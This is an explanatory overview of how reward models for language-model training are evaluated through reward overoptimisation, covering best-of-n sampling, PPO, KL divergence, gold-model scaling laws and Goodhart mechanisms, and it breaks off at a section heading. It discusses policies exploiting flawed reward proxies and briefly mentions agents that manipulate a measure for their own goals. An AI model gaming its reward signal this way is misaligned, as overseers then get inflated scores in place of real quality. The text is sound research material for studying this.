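# Using reward overoptimisation to evaluate reward models: how it is measured and where it misleads

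## Reward models, how policies are optimised against them, and how they are usually tested

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, that represents how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these numbers in place of human judges, who are too slow and costly to grade every answer a model produces during training. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. The language model being adjusted is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the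 actions.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Much of what people ask of a language model cannot be checked this way, so developers use a reward model, whose score is only a proxy for what people want. If a policy is optimised hard enough for that score, its reward can keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Some reward models withstand optimisation better than others, so the amount of overoptimisation might help distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

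### Training on pairs of answers

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A labeller, either a person or another language model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, so each comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The datasets are large. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one set of 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o and another of 80,000 that its makers had selected from existing data.

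Developers build a reward model by copying a language model and replacing its last layer. The original layer produces probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), while the new one outputs a single number at each token. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe keeps only the number at the final token of the answer.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a labeller choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

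loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and to 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points below the rejected one. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

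The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer would leave it unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a 7 from one reward model is not comparable with a 7 from another.

### Scoring each step

A reward model of this kind gives a whole answer one score, so a low score on a long mathematical solution doesn't show which line went wrong. A process reward model scores every step instead. It is trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect and learns to output the probability that a step is correct. The best-known human-labelled set, PRM800K, holds 800,000 such labels. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the gain as a denser signal, because the policy receives a reward after each step, whereas an outcome-level reward arrives only at the end of the solution.

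Ranking whole solutions still requires one score per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Multiplying them penalises longer solutions. Five steps scored 0.9 each give 0.59 and ten give 0.35, even though every step has the same score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the geometric mean, the k-th root of the product of the k step scores, which is 0.9 in both cases.

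### Best-of-n sampling and the distance it moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so all the improvement comes from selection. The method requires n times as much generation for every prompt.

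Selection still changes which answers come out, and a larger n changes this more. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer has one probability under the optimised policy and another under the original policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the answers that the optimised policy gives. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimised policy concentrates on answers that the original seldom gave.

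For best-of-n sampling there is a formula that requires no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. For n = 64 it is 3.17 nats, and for n = 1,024 it is 5.93. Going from 64 samples to 1,024 takes sixteen times the work but less than doubles the divergence. A divergence of 3.17 nats means that the procedure's answers are, on a geometric average, about 24 times as probable as they were under the original policy.

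The formula follows from ranks alone. Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is its position in the reward model's ordering of everything the policy might produce. An ordinary sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the rank of the best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives log n − (n − 1)/n for any reward model and prompt.

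This reasoning assumes that the policy can produce a practically unlimited number of different answers. When it can't, the formula overstates the distance, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. This happens when a policy has just two equally likely answers, because selection can at most make it always give the better one. The formula is reasonable for long free-form answers, but it measures how strongly one has selected and only approximately how far the policy has moved.

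### PPO

The other common method changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. The trained policy needs only one sample per prompt.

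Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the original policy, so that what PPO maximises is

average reward − β × KL(optimised policy, original policy)

where β sets how heavily distance counts. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, the penalty goes straight into the reward: each answer's score drops by β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. With β = 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 10 nats loses half a point. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) gives the reason for the penalty, which is to keep the reward model reliable. Its training pairs cover only some kinds of answer, and its scores deserve less trust the further the policy strays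 from them.

A penalty of half a point may be severe or trivial, depending on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. The same β may therefore restrain a policy more under one reward model than under another, which makes it harder to compare reward models by training a policy with each.

### The usual test

Most evaluations of reward models use a fixed set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and don't involve a policy. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%. The standard example is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), introduced as the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Its core is 2,985 trios of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, covering ordinary chat (358), harder chat questions with deceptive wrong answers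 (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). A typical reasoning item pairs a working piece of code with a version that contains a bug.

The best reward model in the original RewardBench paper scored 89.0 overall, which left little room for improvement. RewardBench 2, released a year later, is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the correct answer from a set that also contains three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% on those prompts. On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

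This kind of accuracy is easy to measure and understand, but it counts a win by a hundredth of a point the same as a win by ten points. The answers in the test set also come from whichever models the benchmark's makers sampled, and these may not resemble the policy that someone later wants to train.

### Correlation and r²

A benchmark for reward models is good if the models that score well on it go on to produce good policies. The evidence on this comes as correlations. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a graph of one quantity against another lie to a straight line. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. When Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models on seven sets of tasks, the average result correlated with the RewardBench 2 score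 at r = 0.87. This gives an r² of about 0.76, so a straight-line fit to the benchmark score leaves about a quarter of the variation between reward models unaccounted for.

A smaller set of their figures shows how a few weak reward models can make the evidence for a benchmark look stronger than it is. It covers twelve reward models from the same family as the policy that wrote the answers. One scored 67.9 on the benchmark and brought the policy to 53.8 with best-of-n sampling; another scored 42.0 and brought it to 49.8; the worst scored 6.1 and brought it to 20.8. Over all twelve, r² works out at 0.86. It falls to 0.51 without the three models that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped preference labels, and to 0.12 if the weakest of the remaining nine is also left out.

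The benchmark was the same for all three of those figures. Including a few very bad reward models widens the range of scores and makes almost any sensible test look predictive. A developer choosing a reward model has to tell apart several decent ones, which is much harder. Experiments in this field often use only ten or fifteen reward models, so r² depends heavily on the mix of models included.

Some papers report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which replaces each value with its rank and ignores the distances between values. The rank correlation for the nine properly trained reward models above is 0.61. Squaring a correlation to get r² removes its sign, so a benchmark that ranked reward models exactly backwards could still have an r² of 1.

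### The cost of finding out directly

Reward models can be tested directly by training a policy with each one and seeing which policy turns out best. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard, but also "prohibitively expensive", and the cost limited them to nine reward models. For each one, they trained a separate copy of the same language model using a simpler method than PPO. They then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models' answers. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models but PPO, which takes more compute, with only 17. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, say the cost of computing is an obstacle to open research in this area.

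Testing a reward model by optimising a policy against it is expensive, and the result may not carry over to other training setups. Kim and colleagues note that optimising a policy involves many ad hoc choices, including the algorithm, the computing budget and the hyperparameters (settings such as β and the learning rate). Pan and colleagues add the training data and the way the policy samples its answers. Sun and van der Schaar stress that no algorithm is best on every task, so there is no neutral choice to standardise on. A policy may perform poorly because the reward model is bad, or because β is unsuitable even though the reward model is decent, and one cannot tell which from a single training run. Frick and colleagues therefore limit their findings to the base model and training method they used.

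Developers therefore want a measure that predicts how well a policy will perform before they train anything. Pairwise accuracy is the usual candidate, although *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) noted that how well it predicts a policy's performance remained an open question.

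## Overoptimisation and the curve that shows it

Overoptimisation develops only as selection or training pushes the proxy reward up, so a test on a fixed set of answers can't reveal it. To see it, researchers optimise a policy by increasing amounts and plot the proxy reward at each amount alongside a measure of quality they trust more. The proxy reward keeps climbing, while the trusted measure usually climbs at first, then flattens and falls.

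Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, plotted an early curve of this kind using human judgements. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the original policy than others. Labellers compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased further, labellers preferred them less often, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with the labellers' preferences.

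### Replacing the raters with a gold model

Each point on such a curve requires many human judgements, and fitting a formula to the curve requires many points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score is the truth by definition within the experiment. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

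Scores from different reward models don't share a zero point or a unit, so Gao and colleagues also put them on a common scale. They shifted each model's scores so that the unoptimised policy averaged 0, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence on validation pairs.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

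In an online discussion of the paper, its first author, posting as leogao, listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want: the model has to score answers unlike those it learned from, it fits its labels imperfectly, and the labels may not reflect what the labellers really wanted. The gold-model experiment reproduces the first two gaps but not the third, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models resemble one another. If a proxy and the gold model make the same mistakes, the gold curve will look better than a curve drawn from human ratings.

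Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But they had trouble seeing the decline under best-of-n sampling. Compute limited them to 12,500 samples per prompt, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts, and they reversed a quarter of the training labels to make the decline show up clearly. Human annotators disagree at roughly that rate, so the choice is defensible, but whether a gold curve visibly turns down depends on the noise in the labels and on how much optimisation the researchers can run.

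### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain the square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a policy changes slightly, its average reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that size. Early in training, reward should therefore be linear in √KL, and in their runs it roughly was.

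The fitted formulas for the average gold reward R are

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Broadly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement. The researchers fit both constants separately for each reward model and method.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. The caption to one of the paper's figures gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that value of d.

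Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n sampling. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. With 60,000 samples, the divergence is 10 nats, d is 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 0.66. Taking about 400 times as many samples therefore loses a third of the gain. The gold reward would reach zero at 16 nats, because a best-of-n curve always returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. A reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times (e²) the KL of its peak, so its decline is gentler even relative to its own peak.

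Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

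Later evidence doesn't single out the logarithmic formula either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They found the same hump in how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the reference ones. The logarithmic formula fitted it well, but so did a quadratic in d, the kind of curve Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling.

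The constants change systematically with the size of the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every size and let only β vary, and β fell as reward models grew. With larger reward models, gold reward therefore peaked after more optimisation and at a higher value. The amount of training data also mattered, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

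### Four quantities on the same graph

The claim that one reward model overoptimises less than another can refer to at least four quantities. The height of the gold peak is the best quality a developer can get by stopping in time. The distance to the peak is how much optimisation the reward model can take before quality drops. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is how much the reward model exaggerates the policy's progress. The loss relative to optimising the gold reward itself is the quality given up by using the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows this loss by adding a curve for a policy optimised directly on the gold reward, which only rises.

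These quantities can rank two reward models in opposite orders. Reward model A, from the example above, has α = 1 and β = 0.25, while reward model B has α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. We assume that the proxy score rises by 1.2 per unit of d for A and by 0.9 for B. We also assume that gold scores follow a normal distribution, so the best of 147 answers by gold score averages about 2.6.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
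|---|---|---|
| Height of the gold peak | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Distance to the peak | 4 nats (about 147 samples) | 9 nats (about 22,000 samples) |
| Proxy score minus gold score, at 4 nats | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Loss against optimising the gold reward, at 4 nats | 1.6 | 1.8 |

With B, the gold reward peaks at more than twice the divergence it does with A, and B's scores are less exaggerated. But A gives better answers at every divergence up to about 7 nats, or 3,300 samples per prompt. With 16 samples, which is far more common, the gold reward reaches 0.90 with A and 0.63 with B. A developer who chose B for its later peak would therefore get worse answers unless they sampled thousands of times per prompt.

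Gao and colleagues found something similar when they changed the size of the policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Any single measure of overoptimisation must give more weight to some of these quantities than to others. This includes γ, which Kim and colleagues derive from the area between two curves.

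Some curves have no peak to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n sampling never lowers the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. These are the shapes to expect when quality changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues offer a proof that the curve turns at most once under best-of-n sampling for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the answers between the top 10% and the top 1% of the proxy's ranking are good, those between the top 1% and the top 0.01% are bad, and those above that are good again. As n grows, the selected answers move up through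 these bands, and quality rises, falls and rises again.

### Why the gold score falls

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal diverge under optimisation. Gao and colleagues use these mechanisms to interpret the terms of their formulas.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, selecting the highest proxy scores also selects for lucky errors. When both parts follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

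Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

points of gold score. With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is really only 1 point better. The gain is half of what it seemed, but it is still a gain, and it stays one however hard the selection. Noise of this kind therefore can't produce a falling curve. Gao and colleagues connect it with α: the proxy score rises roughly in a straight line in d, and the amount by which its slope exceeds α measures the regressional effect.

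Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers for which the relation between proxy and goal seen in training no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well after more text has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to explain most of the fall in gold reward, and so most of β. If they are right, larger reward models have a lower β because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

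In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look the same as the regressional one in their data, so they don't give it a separate term in their formulas. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the measure to pursue its own goals. Gao and colleagues assume it played no part in their results because their models were too weak, and they warn that the formulas may break down for policies capable of it.

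The link between extremal Goodhart and β is a plausible reading that the experiments don't test. The argument that noise can't bend the curve downwards holds for normally distributed errors, but not necessarily for others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. A few greatly overrated answers could then lower the curve even if optimisation never reached unfamiliar kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the shape of the gold curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In the online discussion, leogao agreed with a reader who doubted that the effects separate so neatly, saying that the division is "a bit blurry" apart from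 part of the regressional case.

### Why KL divergence doesn't compare methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. In their experiments, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also started to fall at a much higher KL. The divergence of best-of-n sampling grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO's updates build on one another, so without a KL penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

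A policy's KL divergence can rise because of changes in wording that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding very little KL. A PPO policy at 20 nats may therefore be less overoptimised than a best-of-n procedure at 8. The practical ranges of the two methods also differ. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning typically reaches about 10 nats before true quality starts to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need around 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

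Best-of-n sampling and PPO look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. However, PPO at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score later peaks higher.

KL figures from different papers need similar care. Coste and colleagues use the usual formula to calculate KL divergence for best-of-n sampling. For PPO, they average half the squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, because the direct estimate is noisy and can be negative. Their PPO plots run to 150 nats and their best-of-n plots to 8.4 nats, a difference they attribute to both the algorithms and the way they calculate KL.

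### Splitting the preference data

A developer with real human labels has no gold model, but can still look for overoptimisation. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against the "train" reward model and scored the results with the "test" reward model. Errors that one model learns from the particular comparisons in its half shouldn't recur in the other, so if the policy exploits those errors, its train score will increasingly exceed its test score.

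The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train reward model scored the policy higher than the test reward model did. The researchers repeated this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

The method needs no extra labelling, but each reward model learns from only half the data. It also measures only the gap, one of the four quantities above, and uses an imperfect judge in place of the gold model. The two scores can separate while true quality is still rising, or agree while it falls, since Bai and colleagues point out that both reward models may have the same weaknesses. If the labellers in both halves favoured long answers, both reward models would give padded answers high scores, and the scores would stay together as the policy got wordier.

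Earlier in the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek professional help whenever they expressed displeasure. This happened because labellers had picked the more harmful of two replies for the harmlessness data, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about how to answer a difficult request well. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policies were overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness. Splitting the data in half would not have exposed this, because both halves lacked the same information about good replies.

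### The 2026 scaling law

Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the gain in gold reward over the unoptimised policy. Up to a constant factor, it is

gain ≈ √min{ log M, K }

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. While K is the smaller of the two, the gain grows as √K, just as the early part of the older curves does. Once K passes log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out still better answers, and further optimisation has nothing to work with.

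The theory behind the formula assumes that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no policy can gain more than the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The σ√(2K) limit holds even for a policy that optimises the gold reward directly. When K is 4 nats, this limit is 2.83 standard deviations, slightly above the 2.6 that best-of-n sampling achieves with the gold reward in the example above.

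Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the peak gold reward with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. A straight line in √log M fitted the peaks with an r² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and 0.97 for the largest. With noisy labels, which they tested only on the two smaller sizes, the r² was about 0.95 to 0.96. Ten points on a smooth curve can't distinguish similar formulas very well, and for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted about equally well, with an r² of 0.990. Prediction tests favoured √log M for the two larger sizes. The data clearly rule out much faster growth, since a fit to √M had an r² of only 0.80.

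Returns to data are therefore very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 and √log M by only 1.4.

The new law has no falling part, so it doesn't replace the older formulas, which still describe the decline in gold reward. The proxy in the theory is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Its average score for any policy therefore equals that policy's average gold reward, and a larger KL budget can never make the best achievable average worse. Trained reward models fall short of this ideal and overrate some answers, which is why their gold curves can turn down. The 2026 results do limit the height of the peak. Under best-of-n sampling, that height is α²/4β, which should grow only about as fast as √log M as data accumulates, however α and β change individually.

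Aouad and colleagues also recommend setting the KL budget at about log(pM). Their reported fits test the height of the peak, not this rule, and a developer would have to guess p to apply it. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but they did not train any policies, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for PPO.

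## Why reward models of equal accuracy can produce different policies

Accuracy is the usual basis for choosing a reward model without training any policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested how well it predicts the quality of the optimised policy in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but the correlation was weak, and reward models of nearly equal accuracy can produce quite different policies.

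### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues gathered about 112,000 comparisons from public datasets, made ten versions of the set, and flipped a different share of the labels in each. Any label flipped in one version was also flipped in every version with a larger share, so the versions with 10% and 15% flipped differ on 5% of their labels. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct each time.

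Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench answer pairs on which it prefers the same answer as the gold model. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers optimised it against every reward model in two ways: best-of-n sampling, with 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, and PPO with no KL penalty.

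The outcome they wanted to predict is policy regret, the gold reward that a policy loses because it was optimised for the proxy instead of the gold reward. Strictly, regret compares the policy with the best possible policy at the same KL divergence, which nobody can find in practice. Wen and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

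G_start is the original policy's average gold reward. G_proxy is the average after optimising against the proxy, and G_gold is the average after optimising against the gold model with the same settings. If G_start is 0, G_proxy is 1.5 and G_gold is 2.0, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio means a smaller loss. A ratio of 1 means that optimising against the proxy improved the policy as much as optimising against the gold model did, 0 means that the proxy brought no improvement, and a negative ratio means that the proxy made the policy worse.

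Best-of-n sampling with the same n gives both policies the same nominal KL divergence. But PPO can move two policies by different amounts even with the same settings, so the ratio then also reflects how far each policy moved during training.

### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for PPO. The corresponding Pearson correlations, 0.752 and 0.640, give r² values of 0.57 and 0.41. The most accurate proxy often didn't produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues scored it 1 if its policy ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO.

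These figures are less precise than they appear. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they aren't independent. An appendix also gives a Spearman correlation of 0.484 for PPO without a KL penalty, while the main results give 0.610 for the same setting. That gap is larger than most of the measured effects of changing the test set.

When all the test answers came from the policy that would later be optimised, the correlation between accuracy and optimisation results fell to 0.644 for best-of-n sampling and rose only to 0.648 for PPO. The quality of the answers mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one, and PPO results best when they contained a top answer and a middling one. They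 suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively and therefore depends more on how the proxy ranks very good answers.

The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Best-of-n results on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. Under PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results fell to 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the PPO correlation, and rewording more of them weakened it further.

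Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The gains are small, but the results varied less than half as much between sampled test sets. Labelling five answers takes more comparisons than labelling two. When the number of comparisons was held fixed, extra answers still helped for best-of-n sampling but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

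### If the errors were plain noise

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if a proxy's only fault were the regressional effect from the previous section. They assumed that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. As before, the share of any gain in proxy score that is real is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. They call this share the "degree of overoptimisation", although a higher value means less exaggeration. It is a different quantity from Kim and colleagues' γ.

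The link to accuracy comes from comparing two ordinary answers. The difference between their gold scores and the difference between their proxy scores are both normal with mean zero, and the correlation between these differences is √share. The proxy orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. Wen and colleagues compute the probability of this numerically, but a standard result for correlated normal variables gives it directly:

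accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√share)/π

If half the gain is real, √share is 0.707, its arcsine is π/4, and the accuracy is 75%. The same assumptions determine the normalised drop ratio for best-of-n sampling. For any n, selecting by a score whose correlation with the gold score is √share gives √share times the gain from selecting by the gold score itself.

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real | Normalised drop ratio |
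|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 98% | 0.99 |

A reward model can therefore be useful even if it greatly overestimates the policy's improvement. At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent improvement is not real, but the policy still gets 71% of the improvement that the gold model could have given it. The table also suggests that a few points of accuracy matter much more for a weak reward model than for a strong one.

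If this model were right, developers could rely on accuracy alone. Two reward models of equal accuracy would produce the same gold curve once their scores were put on a common scale, and the curve would never start to fall.

### Gold curves that the noise model can't explain

In the experiments, several gold-proxy pairs fell well away from the predicted relation, and the gold curves had different shapes at similar accuracies. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, gold scores under best-of-n sampling rose and then stayed almost level, but when 15% of its training labels were flipped, gold scores fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues conclude that other kinds of Goodhart effect occurred in the second case, and that accuracy doesn't reveal them.

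The comparison has a weakness, because the curves were measured with different gold models. A gold model trained on 15% wrong labels probably has quirks of its own, and proxies that don't share them lose gold score. Still, independent normal noise can't produce a falling curve with either gold model, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) doubt the assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true quality. They proved that if errors are independent and extreme errors are rare enough, harder optimisation improves true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. They then looked for extreme scores in Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Its scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests but does not prove that its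 errors were not extreme either. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that gold curves like those of Gao and colleagues fall because the errors depend on the quality of the answer. They add that a more thorough search might still find extreme scores, and that OpenAI's reward models may differ from open ones.

One of their examples shows how little it takes. True quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for those within 1 of the average it adds normal noise with standard deviation 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy has no overall bias towards any kind of answer. Among answers that score above 1, the average true quality works out at 0.74. Among those that score above 3, it is only 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say the average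 tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but either way it stops growing with the proxy score.)

### Errors among the best answers

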